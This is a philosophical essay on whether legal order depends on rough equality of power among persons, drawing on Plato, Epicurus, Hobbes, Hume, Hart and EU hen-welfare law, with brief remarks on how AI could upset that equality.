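# Does law depend on rough equality of power among persons, and what would AI do to it?

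## What the claim says

Philosophers since ancient Greece have suggested that people live under law because they are roughly equal in power. Glaucon, a speaker in Plato's *Republic*, gives one version of the idea. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume developed others in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart restated it in 1961.

Suppose two neighbours disagree about where a fence should run. One is younger and stronger, but the other could set fire to his house while he sleeps. Each wants the extra strip of land but stands to lose far more in a feud than the strip is worth, so both have a reason to accept a rule about boundaries and a judge to apply it. A farmer and a hen have no such reason to come to terms, because the hen can peck but cannot seriously harm the farmer or withhold its eggs as a threat, and the farmer collects the eggs without its consent.

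The equality thesis is the claim that legal order depends on rough equality of power, moral understanding, or both among those it covers. Rough equality allows for large differences. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart granted that people differ in strength and even more in intellect, but argued that no individual is so far ahead that he can dominate the others without cooperation "for more than a short period". A heavyweight boxer is therefore the rough equal of his neighbours. A dictator is too, because a dictator's power consists mostly of other people's willingness to carry out orders.

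### Law, power and moral understanding

A legal order is a lasting system of public rules that recognised officials apply and that most people under it mostly follow. This is close to Hart's test, which *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?* reduces to two questions: whether people generally obey the rules that govern their conduct, and whether officials share further rules for recognising and applying those rules. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen illustrated the boundary between law and mere force with a thief and a policeman, an example that appears in *The Practice of Fidelity to Law* (1970). Both give orders and may use force, but only the policeman is authorised by a rule that belongs to a generally effective system.

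The rule of law demands more than a legal order. It requires those who hold power to use it under general, public and stable rules that bind them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) sums up the political demand as the "mutual subordination of ruler and ruled to law". A country can have a legal order and fall well short of this ideal. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart imagines a simple kingdom where only what the king, Rex I, enacts is law, and no custom or constitution limits what he may enact. The kingdom still has a legal order, since everyone can tell what the law is by checking whether Rex enacted it.

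The difference affects how much the equality thesis has to prove. A ruler far stronger than his subjects might still find it convenient to govern them by published rules, but it is harder to explain why he would follow those rules himself. Legal philosophers disagree about whether self-interest would lead him to do so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* shows. Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to a sharp knife, as useful to a murderer as to a surgeon, and held that even deeply unjust rulers will normally need it to get what they want. John Finnis and Nigel Simmonds doubt that, because a tyrant who must obey his own statutes has less freedom to act, and it is not obvious what he would gain by giving fair notice to people whose lives he does not respect. If Finnis and Simmonds are right, something other than the ruler's convenience has to hold him to the rules.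 One proposal, the equality thesis, is that the power of the people he rules does this.

Power is the ability to get one's way with others whether or not they agree. Force is the plainest means, but wealth, control of something others need, and skill at deceiving them also count. The thesis is worth arguing about only if "power" means power that a party would have without the law's backing. A judge can send a millionaire to prison, but only because bailiffs and gaolers follow the rules that make her a judge. If legal powers like hers counted, the thesis would be nearly circular, because law would rest on an equality that law had itself produced. The evidence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Where courts work well, the strong have less hold over the weak, and an observer can easily mistake this effect of law for its cause.

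Moral understanding is the ability to grasp rules as reasons, apply them to oneself, and answer to others for one's conduct. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas built something like it into his definition of law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a ruler communicates law to the reason of the ruled, so that each of them will treat it as a reason for acting, much as if they had adopted it themselves. Law cannot be communicated to hens in this way. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999), which sets minimum standards for laying hens, imposes duties on governments and, through them, on the owners of hens. The hens are physically confined, in cages that must be "suitably equipped to prevent hens escaping".

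A person can have moral understanding without being good. A swindler has plenty of it, since he has to know what a promise means to other people in order to profit by breaking one. Moral understanding also doesn't depend on power, since a frail old man may have it in full and a tiger has none.

### Four versions of the thesis

"Depends on" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them is often taken as an argument for the rest. Four versions need separate treatment:

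1. Origin: law first arises among people who are roughly equal.
2. Stability: law lasts only while rough equality lasts.
3. Scope: law protects only those who can resist.
4. Justification: people owe justice only to their rough equals.

The origin and stability versions of the claim are independent, so one can be true where the other is false. Suppose twenty farming families of similar means settle in a valley, agree on rules for sharing water, and choose a judge. A century later one family owns most of the land and employs most of the others, yet the judge still sits and sometimes rules against that family. The origin version is true of this valley, but the stability version is false. Now suppose an invading army disarms the inhabitants of another valley and imposes a code on them. Within a generation the inhabitants recover enough weapons and numbers for the invaders to need their cooperation,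 and only this keeps the code from decaying into plunder. The stability version is true of this second valley, but the origin version is false because the law began among unequals.

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models a legal order in which no central authority punishes anyone. Ordinary people deter wrongdoing by punishing wrongdoers collectively, as Hadfield and Weingast think people did before there were nation states. The model fits the origin version of the claim fairly well, since collective punishment works only on a wrongdoer whom the others can hurt by acting together. It shows that law could begin without a dominant ruler, but historians and archaeologists would have to establish whether the first legal orders in fact grew up among rough equals.

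The scope version, read literally, is false, because European Union law protects hens, which did nothing to bring that protection about and could not have. A hen in what the directive calls an enriched cage must have at least 750 square centimetres of cage area, somewhat more than a sheet of A4 paper, along with a nest, litter to scratch in and 15 centimetres of perch. Someone must also inspect her every day.

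A defender of the scope version can reply that the hens' protection is a matter between humans, and a recent lawsuit supports this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), around 1.4 million people signed a petition for a ban on cages in farming. In 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, announced that it would put forward a ban by the end of 2023. It did not, and the petition's organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour because the Commission had failed to publish a new timeline. The court reasoned that citizens need the timeline to take part in public debate.

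So the judges enforced a duty to keep citizens informed. Gabriela Kubíková of the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, in *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), pointed out that the court "does not order the Commission to ban cages". The dispute was about the hens, but they were not a party to it.

The reply saves the scope version by amending it, so that law protects both those who can resist and those whom someone with power chooses to defend. This is much more plausible, but it is not reassuring to the second group, whose protection depends on what their defenders care about and how much it burdens everyone else. For example, the same directive that gives hens perches also lets member states authorise beak trimming, provided that qualified staff do it before the birds are ten days old.

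Unlike the other three versions, the justification version is a claim about what people ought to do, so no discovery about the history of law could establish or refute it. Farmers might owe hens nothing as a matter of justice, and voters might still require larger cages out of kindness. The justification version would then be true and the literal scope version false. Conversely, if no law restrained the guards in a prison camp, almost everyone would still say that the guards were treating the prisoners unjustly. Hume thought that humans would owe gentle treatment, but not strictly justice, to creatures too weak to make their resentment felt.

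Ancient writers did not always separate the questions of scope and justification. In *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus answered both by describing justice as a compact neither to injure nor be injured. He concluded that there is no justice or injustice among animals that cannot make such compacts, or among tribes that cannot or will not. Hart's condition is rough equality of power, whereas Epicurus's is the ability to make an agreement, which a tiger lacks as much as a hen does. His view is therefore closer to the form of the thesis that rests on understanding than to the form that rests on power.

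### Three kinds of equality

People who praise equality in connection with law usually mean equality before the law, not equality of power. Equality before the law means that the same rules and the same courts apply to everyone. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey gave the classic statement when he wrote that in England every man, "whatever be his rank or condition", is subject to the ordinary law and the ordinary courts. A prime minister and the woman who cleaned his office were equal in this sense if the same court could try either of them for assault, even though he had far more power than she did.

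Dicey's formula needs a qualification because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, officials need some powers that private citizens lack. They also need extra restrictions so that others can hold them to account. Equality before the law therefore allows different rules for a police officer and a motorist, as long as the officer is accountable under public rules for how she uses her powers. It does not allow the literacy tests that officials in the Jim Crow South used to keep African Americans from voting. Those tests are the leading example in *Generality and hierarchy*, a book chapter on legal equality. A reading test sounds like a rule for everybody, and a reader could not tell from its wording alone whom it was for.

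Equal moral worth, a separate idea, means that each person's life and interests matter as much as anyone else's. On most modern views, a newborn baby has it despite having no power and no moral understanding yet. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew on a related idea when he argued that rulers should treat people as free persons and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "fundamentally the equals of their rulers". He meant that subjects are entitled to this standing, not that they are as powerful as their rulers.

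In its power form, the equality thesis is that people are equal before the law because they are equal in power. They are subject to the same courts because no one is strong enough to refuse them. This implies nothing about moral worth unless one adds the justification version. A person can believe that all human beings matter equally and also fear that the law will stop treating them equally once some are strong enough to refuse its courts. Declaring that everyone has equal worth does not remove that fear, because it gives nobody any power.

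### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. For example, a quorum is necessary for a committee to pass a motion but not sufficient, since the members present may vote the motion down.

The claim that law depends on rough equality means that rough equality is necessary for law. One clear case of a lasting legal order among grossly unequal parties would refute the stability version. Wars between equals would not refute it, because they would show only that equality is not sufficient, and hardly anyone claims that it is. Hobbes expected rough equals without a government to fight. Hart thought that rules would be impossible among devils willing to destroy others whatever the harm to themselves, and this would be true even if the devils were evenly matched.

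A weaker claim is that equality makes law more likely or easier to maintain but isn't necessary for it. A single counterexample can't refute this claim, so testing it means comparing many societies. Some writers who state the stronger thesis probably believe the weaker one.

If law requires rough equality of power, it cannot survive the loss of that equality, and neither careful drafting nor good intentions will save it. If equality is only one of several supports, law may survive without it, and the practical task is to find out what the other supports are and how far law can rely on them.

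Artificial intelligence (AI) could end rough equality in two ways. First, it could create parties far more capable than any person. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction, to become subjects of law in practice. He reasons that their conduct will either comply with the law or break it, whatever their formal status. Second, AI could give a few people the power of many. Lazar (2024) observes that people are already increasingly subject to power that others exercise through automated systems. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does. Weizenbaum's troops existed only inside a computer, but a ruler who had their equivalent outside it could do without the human cooperation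 that, in Hart's account, every strong man has so far needed.

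## Mutual vulnerability as the source of law

The best-known argument for the equality thesis starts from the premise that anyone can seriously harm anyone else, so nobody is safe while others are free to attack. Most people would lose far more from others' freedom to attack than they would gain from their own, so everyone does better if everyone holds back. But a promise to hold back gives little protection if breaking it has no consequences. People therefore need rules about what counts as an attack and someone to enforce them, which together are the beginnings of law.

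The later steps all depend on the first. A man whom nobody could hurt would gain no safety by giving up his freedom to attack, because he would already be safe.

### A pact among the vulnerable

Glaucon gives an early version of the argument in book II of Plato's *Republic*. He reports an opinion that doing wrong benefits the wrongdoer, but by less than suffering wrong harms the victim. People who have experienced both, and who "lack the power" to do wrong without suffering it, agree to do neither wrong nor have it done to them. On this view, law begins with that agreement, and justice is a compromise between the best outcome, wronging others with impunity, and the worst, being wronged without the power to retaliate.

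Plato has Glaucon add that anyone strong enough to do wrong and escape the consequences would be mad to join such a pact. Glaucon illustrates this with a story about a ring that makes its wearer invisible. If a just man and an unjust man each had one, he says, they would soon behave in the same way. The ring protects its wearer because his victims can't tell whom to punish, even though it makes him no stronger. The argument therefore requires people to be able to identify an attacker as well as hit back.

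Glaucon doesn't believe this himself. Plato has him put the case so that Socrates can refute it, and Socrates spends much of the rest of the dialogue arguing that the just person is happier than the unjust one. Socrates also gives a different origin for political life, in which people settle together because nobody can supply all his own needs. A farmer, for example, needs someone to make his plough. On that account, people have a reason to live together even if none of them fears the others.

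Epicurus held that justice exists only in the compacts people make at particular times and places. The fullest surviving Epicurean history of how such compacts began is in a poem by the Roman writer Lucretius, which Robitzsch (2024) examines in *The Origin of Justice*. The first humans in the poem are hardy and solitary, and they need no pact. Then fire, huts and family life make them softer and give them children to protect. Neighbours agree neither to harm nor to suffer harm, and they use cries and gestures to ask that their women and children be protected. Most people keep the agreement, but nobody can punish those who don't. Kings arise, build citadels for their own safety, and fall. People accept magistrates and laws with penalties only after a period of feuding has made them tired of violence.

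Lucretius was guessing at the past, and Robitzsch treats his account as an inference to the best explanation. But it adds to Glaucon's account that vulnerability can change, since the pact becomes useful only once people are easier to hurt, and that an agreement about justice can exist long before there is law to enforce it. Robitzsch notes that this middle stage closely resembles Hart's description of small societies without courts, which can get by on shared rules as long as the rules restrict violence and only a minority break them.

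The pact also covers people who could not have forced others to include them. Robitzsch argues that the heads of households protect the weak out of self-interest, since a community that spares its weaker members may be more stable and anyone may one day be injured or infirm. He doubts that the pact has to include weak people who threaten nobody and whom no household counts as its own. Like the hens' perches, their protection would depend on what other parties happen to want.

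The Epicureans also had an answer to Glaucon's ring. The excerpts in *Epicurus on Justice* include the doctrine that injustice is bad only because of the fear of getting caught. Lucretius adds that a wrongdoer can never be rid of that fear, since many people have revealed their own crimes by talking in their sleep. This gives ordinary criminals a reason to behave, but it would not deter someone whom the victims could identify but not punish.

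### Melos and the other side of the argument

If people are protected because they can hurt others, those who can't should expect no protection. Athenian envoys drew this conclusion in 416 BC, when Athens sent a fleet to make the island of Melos submit. In the historian Thucydides' *Melian Dialogue*, the envoys refuse to discuss whether the attack is just. They say practical people know that "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel".

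The Melians reply that Athens has its own reason to respect appeals to fairness. If the empire ever falls, the Athenians will want to make such appeals themselves, since their enemies will take heavy revenge. The Athenian envoys say they are content to take that risk. They offer to let the Melians keep their land if they pay tribute, which would spare both sides a siege. The Melians refuse. After the siege, the Athenians kill the men, sell the women and children into slavery, and send 500 colonists to settle the island.

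Bosworth observes in *The humanitarian aspect of the Melian Dialogue* (2013) that most readers see the dialogue as a model of imperial brutality. It is weaker as evidence about law, because Athens and Melos had no common court or government, and Thucydides, who was in exile at the time, must have composed much of it himself. The Melians argued that a strong party may later need mercy, and Athens's surrender to Sparta only twelve years later suggests that they had a point. A party that is safe this year may still be vulnerable over its lifetime. But the Melian argument gives a power that never expects to be weak no reason to show mercy.

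Friedrich Nietzsche thought the envoys were right about where justice comes from. In section 92 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he imagined two powers, neither clearly superior, that would only damage each other by fighting. So they come to terms, and each gives up what it values less for what it values more. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he summed up the passage by calling equilibrium the presupposition of all contracts and therefore of all law.

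Nietzsche also held that people forget this origin. Over many generations parents teach their children to admire just acts, until justice seems to have nothing to do with self-interest. If people do forget, the case for the stability version of the equality thesis is weaker, because they may keep to their ancestors' agreement after the balance of power that led to it has gone.

### Hobbes's equality leads to war

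Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nature has made people so equal that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret scheming or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thought people even more equal in mind than in body, setting aside science, which few possess. His main reason was that practical wisdom comes from experience, which people acquire at much the same rate. He added, with some irony, that everyone is satisfied with his share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution.

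These claims are less sweeping than they sound. Hobbes's equality is closer to a threshold, in that each person is dangerous enough that nobody can safely ignore him. A frail man who would lose a fair fight with a soldier could still poison him. *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* (Hoekstra, 2007) gives further reasons why natural differences would not settle into a stable hierarchy: someone who is weaker in one respect may be stronger in another, and hardly anyone accepts that he is inferior.

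Hobbes used equality to explain war. People of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows this about the other and has reason to strike first. Even a man content with a small farm has to worry that his neighbours will come for it, and may decide to subdue them before they do. Others fight over insults. Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two, so people can be at war without fighting all the time. In this condition there is no "common power" over everyone, and Hobbes held that without one there is no law.

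Many readers have seen this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Suppose two neighbours each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, he scores 4 and his victim 0. Each neighbour therefore does better by attacking, since he scores 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack, and each scores 1 when he could have scored 3.

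As Hoekstra explains, on this reading the sovereign changes the payoffs. If a sovereign takes 2 points from anyone who attacks, attacking a peaceful neighbour earns only 2, and answering an attack with an attack earns minus 1. Holding back is now better in both cases. With a penalty of that size, the sovereign has to catch more than half of all attackers, because at exactly half the expected penalty is 1, which only cancels the gain from attacking. Glaucon's ring would reduce the wearer's chance of getting caught to zero, so no penalty, however severe, would deter them.

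A possible objection is that neighbours usually meet more than once, so they may learn to cooperate without a sovereign if each answers peace with peace and attack with attack. Hoekstra replies that this works only when the early encounters are not too dangerous. In Hobbes's natural condition, losing the first encounter may mean death, and killing a neighbour removes a threat. Hoekstra also warns against reducing all of Hobbes to this kind of model. Someone who wants to avenge an insult may not care what he gains or loses by doing so.

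Equality is therefore far from enough to produce law, and Hobbes himself described some of what else is needed. He thought people are inclined towards peace because they fear death, want a comfortable life, and hope to earn one by working. Each has reason to be willing to give up the freedom to attack, but only "when others are so too", since anyone who disarms alone becomes prey. Each therefore needs some assurance about the rest, which Hobbes thought words could not provide, because nothing is "more easily broken than a man's word". In his view, only fear of the consequences makes a promise reliable, so there has to be someone whose punishments people fear.

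This makes it hard to explain how law could begin. To set up a sovereign, people have to keep an agreement before there is anyone to enforce it, and if they could do that, they would have less need of a sovereign. The Epicurean story avoids some of the difficulty because its neighbours already live in families and build a fragile trust before they have laws. Robitzsch points out that Hobbes has no comparable stage, and gives this as one reason for rejecting the common description of the Epicurean pact as Hobbesian.

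Hobbes may not have needed to solve the problem. According to Hoekstra, he wrote mainly to frighten people who already had a government into obeying it. Read this way, his argument explains why people should preserve an existing legal order much better than it explains how they came to have one. Of the four versions, it supports stability better than origin.

Rough equality rules out one alternative to law, because nobody is powerful enough to keep the peace by dominating the others single-handed. People must then either live with continual danger or accept common restraints. Whether they manage to accept restraints depends on their fears and hopes, and on how far they can trust one another.

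### Hart's five truisms

Hart rebuilt the argument in chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* without relying on a war of all against all. He assumed only that most people want to go on living, which was also a starting point for Hobbes and Hume. His subject, he wrote, was arrangements for continued existence, not "those of a suicide club". He listed five facts about human life that he considered too obvious to need proof, and argued that as long as they hold, any workable society must have certain rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law. He claimed much less for these rules than is usually claimed for natural law, which is usually understood as moral principles that reason can discover and that human law must satisfy to be valid.

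People are vulnerable to bodily attack, so there must be rules against violence. If there were none, H.L.A. Hart asked, what would be the point of having any others? People are also roughly equal in power, so none of them can do without compromise. Their altruism is limited, and unlike angels, they are tempted to harm others often enough to need rules against it. Resources are limited too. Food has to be grown, and nobody will grow it if passers-by are free to take the crop, so there must be some form of property. Once people divide their work, they also need rules for exchange and promises.

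The last truism is that people have limited understanding and strength of will. Most can see that the rules benefit them in the long run, but some would give in to temptation if nobody punished them for it. Hart saw punishment as a guarantee that those who would obey anyway would not lose out to those who wouldn't, rather than as the normal reason for obeying.

Hart singled out approximate equality because, more than any other fact, it makes the need for mutual restraint obvious. "Even the strongest must sleep at times", he wrote, and a sleeping man has lost his advantage. In his argument, equality also makes punishment possible. The people who support the rules can normally overpower those who break them, but only because no rule-breaker is as strong as a thousand ordinary citizens. If some people were vastly stronger than the rest, trying to punish them might fail, and might be as dangerous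 as their crimes.

Hart imagined what would happen if some men were far stronger than the others and better able to do without rest. They might have much to gain from aggression and little from restraint. The weak would submit to them on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection" (Hart's quotation marks). There would be several strong men, each with a following, who would sometimes fight and sometimes agree on rules about matters not worth fighting over. Hart thought relations between states already illustrated this better than any story about giants.

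He also imagined people who were immune to attack, like animals with a shell. If humans could no longer hurt one another, he wrote, one obvious reason for the commandment not to kill would disappear. A society of such people would lose part of the content of its law. But even if they were perfectly equal, they would still need rules about crops, since a shell does not stop anyone from stealing wheat. The giants are a different case because they would have a reason to ignore rules that everyone else badly needed. A society with a few invulnerable members may therefore lose the ability to apply its law to them.

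Hart claims that law must have this content as a matter of natural rather than logical necessity. The meaning of the word "law" does not require a ban on violence or a system of punishment, but it is no coincidence that almost every legal system has both. A house needs a roof in the same sense, because a roofless house could still be called a house but, given the weather, would be of little use. Hart said that people might not have been vulnerable, approximately equal or short of resources, and that they might one day stop being vulnerable. His argument therefore applies only as long as these facts stay roughly as they are. An AI system that never slept and that nobody could disable would fall outside them, just as the giants do.

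Hart's argument also concerns the reasons people have for accepting rules, and he leaves the causes of their acceptance to psychology and sociology. He gives no history of how law arose, so he does not directly support the origin version. His remarks about punishment do support the stability version, since they describe how enforcement would break down if some people became far stronger than the rest.

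### Why a powerful sovereign is not a counterexample

Hobbes's sovereign commands an army, and any one of his subjects is helpless against him. Hobbes saw no conflict between this and his premise that people start out roughly equal, because he distinguished in *Leviathan* between natural power, meaning faculties of body and mind, and instrumental power, such as riches, reputation and friends. People are roughly equal in natural power. A king may have enormous instrumental power, but someone could kill him in his sleep as easily as they could kill his groom.

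Hart reached the same conclusion without the distinction. He argued that nobody can establish coercive power unless enough people cooperate voluntarily, and that a government's strength comes from these people. The sovereign is therefore strong because the legal order works, while the equality thesis concerns the power people would have without that order.

The reply explains how a legal order can have a powerful ruler at its head, but it does not yield the rule of law. Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a sovereign with absolute power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains as undivided and unlimited. His subjects gain protection from one another, but against the sovereign they keep little except the right to resist attempts to kill them, which Hobbes thought nobody could give up. Mutual vulnerability can hold the ruler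 to the rules only if the ruled remain dangerous to him, and Hobbes wanted them to pose as little danger to him as possible.

Hobbes also allowed in *Leviathan* that a commonwealth could begin with conquest. People who choose a sovereign do so because they fear one another, while the conquered submit because they fear the conqueror, but he held that the sovereign has the same rights in both cases. On his account, then, a legal order can begin with one side at the mercy of the other. Even so, the conqueror is not overwhelmingly powerful by himself, because he needed soldiers to win and will need them to stay in power. This reply would not cover a ruler whose power did not consist of other people's obedience.

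### Who gets the protection

Hart conceded that the argument is limited, because a society must offer the protections of its rules to some of its members but "need not, unfortunately, offer them to all". He gave slave-owning societies as an example, and Nazi Germany and South Africa as more recent parallels. In such places, members of the dominant group may deal scrupulously with one another while using the law to hold down everyone else, who are, in Hart's words, the system's "victims, not its beneficiaries".

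Person for person, enslaved people are roughly their owner's equals in Hobbes's sense, since any of them might kill him in his sleep. He can sleep because other owners, and the officials who serve them, will avenge him. It is therefore too quick to say that these victims were simply too weak and that the cases confirm the scope version of the thesis. Hart noted that a subject group may even be larger than the group that rules it. How large it can be depends on the rulers' weapons, discipline and solidarity, and on how far their victims are unable to organise.

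Equality between individuals is therefore not enough to bring everyone under the law's protection. The dominant group has to include enough people to coerce the rest, and its members need one another's cooperation, so they have reason to treat one another by rules. They have no such reason to extend the rules to people whose support they don't need. Hart thought that law had made this danger worse. A small community that lives by custom has no legislature, courts or police that a dominant group could turn against the others. A state does, so it can oppress large numbers of people in a way that the simpler community could not.

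Hart thought a legal system that serves the vital interests of everyone it governs may keep their allegiance and remain stable. One that serves only a dominant group may have to become steadily more repressive, under what he called "the latent threat of upheaval". That threat is real only while the excluded could do serious damage if they rebelled.

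## Hume's creatures too weak to resist, and what is owed to the weak

The groups Hart described as victims of the law could at least rebel. In *Of Justice*, section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered creatures too weak to rebel and concluded that people would owe them kindness but not justice. His argument is the best-known defence of the justification version of the equality thesis, and critics have aimed most of their moral objections at it.

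### Changing one circumstance at a time

Hume wanted to show that justice comes solely from its usefulness to the public. He imagined changing one circumstance of human life at a time and asked whether rules of justice would still have any use. He mostly used "justice" to mean respect for property, although Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, makes a good case that Hume also meant keeping promises and obeying the law.

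Hume thought that if nature supplied everyone with unlimited food, drink and good weather, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. People already treat air this way. He also thought that if goods stayed scarce but everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, neighbours would not need a boundary between their fields, and nobody would ask for a promise of help from someone already eager to give it.

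Hume then considered the opposite extremes, desperate need and lawlessness. After a shipwreck, people don't think it a crime to grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owned it. A virtuous man among ruffians, far from any government, may arm himself with any sword he can find, because his own respect for property would no longer protect him or anyone else.

Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but people can produce more by working, and although they favour themselves and their friends, they can learn the advantages of behaving fairly. Philosophers now call such background facts the circumstances of justice, because they make rules of justice possible and useful. Hume held that if any of them changed enough to make the rules useless, the obligation to follow the rules would end. That is easy to accept in the land of plenty, where nobody loses anything when the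 rules lapse, but harder to accept when somebody loses something.

### Rational creatures without power

In paragraph 18 Hume imagined a rational species living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that it was "incapable of all resistance" and could never make people feel the effects of its resentment, however badly they provoked it. Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently. But justice would not restrain people in dealing with them, and the creatures could have no rights or property that their masters had to respect. They would have to hand over anything a human wanted, and would keep their other possessions only by permission. Hume would not call this a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

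Hume's creatures are rational and can obey orders, so unlike the animals that Epicurus excluded from justice, they could presumably understand a bargain. Hume excludes them because they lack power and so have nothing to bargain with. They cannot resist at all, so a frail man who could poison a strong one is not among them. Taken literally, Hume's paragraph supports only the claim that justice needs each side to have some power over the other, which is much less than rough equality.

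The case also differs from the earlier ones because the creatures would benefit enormously from property rules, which would help nobody in the land of plenty. The rules are useless only to the people who would have to obey them. Hume calls them "totally useless" because "no inconvenience ever results" from exercising such secure power, and he must mean inconvenience to the powerful. Yet his standard was usefulness to the public. To reach his conclusion, he has to leave the creatures out of the public, and his reason for leaving them out is that they are weak. A defender could reply that "the public" means the members of a society, but Hume's critics dispute whether weakness should exclude anyone from membership.

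In paragraph 19 Hume applied the idea to real cases. He thought humans were plainly in this position towards animals, and he left others to decide how far animals can reason.

He then turned to the European colonisation of the Americas. He took European superiority over "barbarous Indians" for granted, but wrote that it "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them as towards animals, and so led Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the colonists were mistaken. The peoples of the Americas could resist, and often did, so by his own test the colonists owed them justice. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, points out that Hume said too little for us to know how he would have shown that the colonists acted unjustly as well as inhumanely.

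This example is also awkward for Hume because, if he is right about the colonists, a mistaken belief in one's own overwhelming strength can end restraint as effectively as actual strength. And the colonists, who believed that only their humanity restrained them, did not act humanely either.

His last example is women. In many nations, he wrote, men had reduced women to a similar slavery and denied them all property. Men in every country were strong enough, "when united", to maintain this tyranny. But he thought women could commonly "break the confederacy" through their "insinuation, address, and charms", and share men's rights.

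This is a large concession, because if women could escape domination without being able to beat men in a fight, bodily strength is not the only power that counts. Persuasion and affection count too, because men's domination depends on men acting together, and a woman who wins over her brother takes one man out of the alliance against her. But Hume was too optimistic about the results. In the Britain of his day, the common law still gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, and charm had evidently not been enough to change that law.

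Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that relations between men and women led Hume to write the passage. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had not listed equality of power among the conditions of justice, but it had a chapter on chastity and modesty, duties that social conventions imposed on women so that men could be sure which children were theirs. Baier thinks this naturally raised the question of whether women were parties to those conventions, or whether men had made them among themselves.

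### Strength, interdependence or resentment

On the usual reading, Hume added rough equality of physical power to scarcity and limited generosity as a third circumstance of justice. The creatures' "inferior strength" and their inability to resist both support this. Cruise argues that the third circumstance is really interdependence. He notes that Hume tested each of the other two by imagining both extremes. The helpless creatures are one extreme of the third, and Cruise finds the other in paragraph 20, where Hume imagined human beings who could each survive, and even reproduce, entirely alone. They would have no use for justice either, because they wouldn't need one another, regardless of their strength. Cruise concludes that justice applies where each party needs the other, but not where only one does or neither does. He adds that weakness would be a strange reason for excluding animals,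 since many are stronger than people.

Paragraph 21 gives this reading some support. Hume described rules of justice beginning within a family, spreading to a society of several families, and then spreading to other societies as people found it convenient to deal with them. He did not mention any change in strength as the rules spread.

But interdependence alone doesn't explain paragraph 18. The creatures own things that humans want, and they obey orders, so they could be very useful. Their masters might even come to depend on their labour, as slave owners did. The masters still wouldn't need to offer terms, because they could take the labour without consent. Being needed gives a party some power only if it can withhold what others need.

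Baier's reading deals better with this difficulty. She takes the equality that matters to be the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. People can do this by fighting, but also by refusing to work or turning an oppressor's friends against him. This fits what Hume wrote about women, and it also fits animals, since a bull can kill a farmer but bulls cannot organise to punish farmers who mistreat them.

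The choice of reading affects who is owed justice. Suppose a paralysed engineer is the only person who knows how to keep a town's pumps running. A test of bodily strength would exclude her from justice. She would pass the other two tests as long as she could keep her knowledge to herself and nobody could force it out of her.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected that resentment presupposes justice, because to resent an injury is to feel that someone has wronged you. If so, Hume cannot use resentment to explain where justice comes from. But Hume described resentment as a desire, arising directly from nature, to see whoever hurt us suffer for it, and someone can have that desire before there are any rules.

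Baier also softens the passage's conclusion. She observes that children don't make laws, but adults' laws can still give them rights. She thinks the most charitable reading is that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them, not that such conventions never could. This reading replaces a claim about what people owe with a prediction about what they are likely to do, which is much easier to defend.

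### How well kindness protects the weak

The "laws of humanity" still protect Hume's creatures. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac (2015) concludes that this protection is better than nothing but not enough.

People can feel for any creature that suffers, but they mostly help those close to them, and Hume thought nature was wise to arrange this. Nobody calls a man vicious for failing to help distant strangers, and he can easily tell himself that someone nearer will help them. Even within a family or a circle of friends, kindness is largely optional, because people can feel kindly without acting on it.

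Kindness also leaves the imbalance of power in place. In Zagorac's reading, Hume did not think people owed the creatures any protection of interests that conflicted with human ones, but those interests need protection most.

Zagorac's last complaint is that the kind person decides what is good for the weak one. She takes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a planet whose inhabitants face ecological disaster. The travellers offer to take them to another planet where they would live just as well. The inhabitants refuse, so the travellers move them by force, convinced that this is good for them. If the inhabitants had rights, the travellers would have had to take their refusal into account.

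Obligations based on kindness can be firmer than this suggests. Hume thought that a father who neglects his children breaks a moral obligation, and Sugden believes Hume regarded it as no less strict than the obligation to repay a debt. Sugden also notes that in eighteenth-century Britain the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. Taxpayers had to pay whether or not they felt charitable. Humane feeling can therefore produce law, as it did for the hens. But whoever passes such a law can also repeal it, and paupers had little power to prevent this because few of them could vote.

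### How Rawls and Gauthier used the condition

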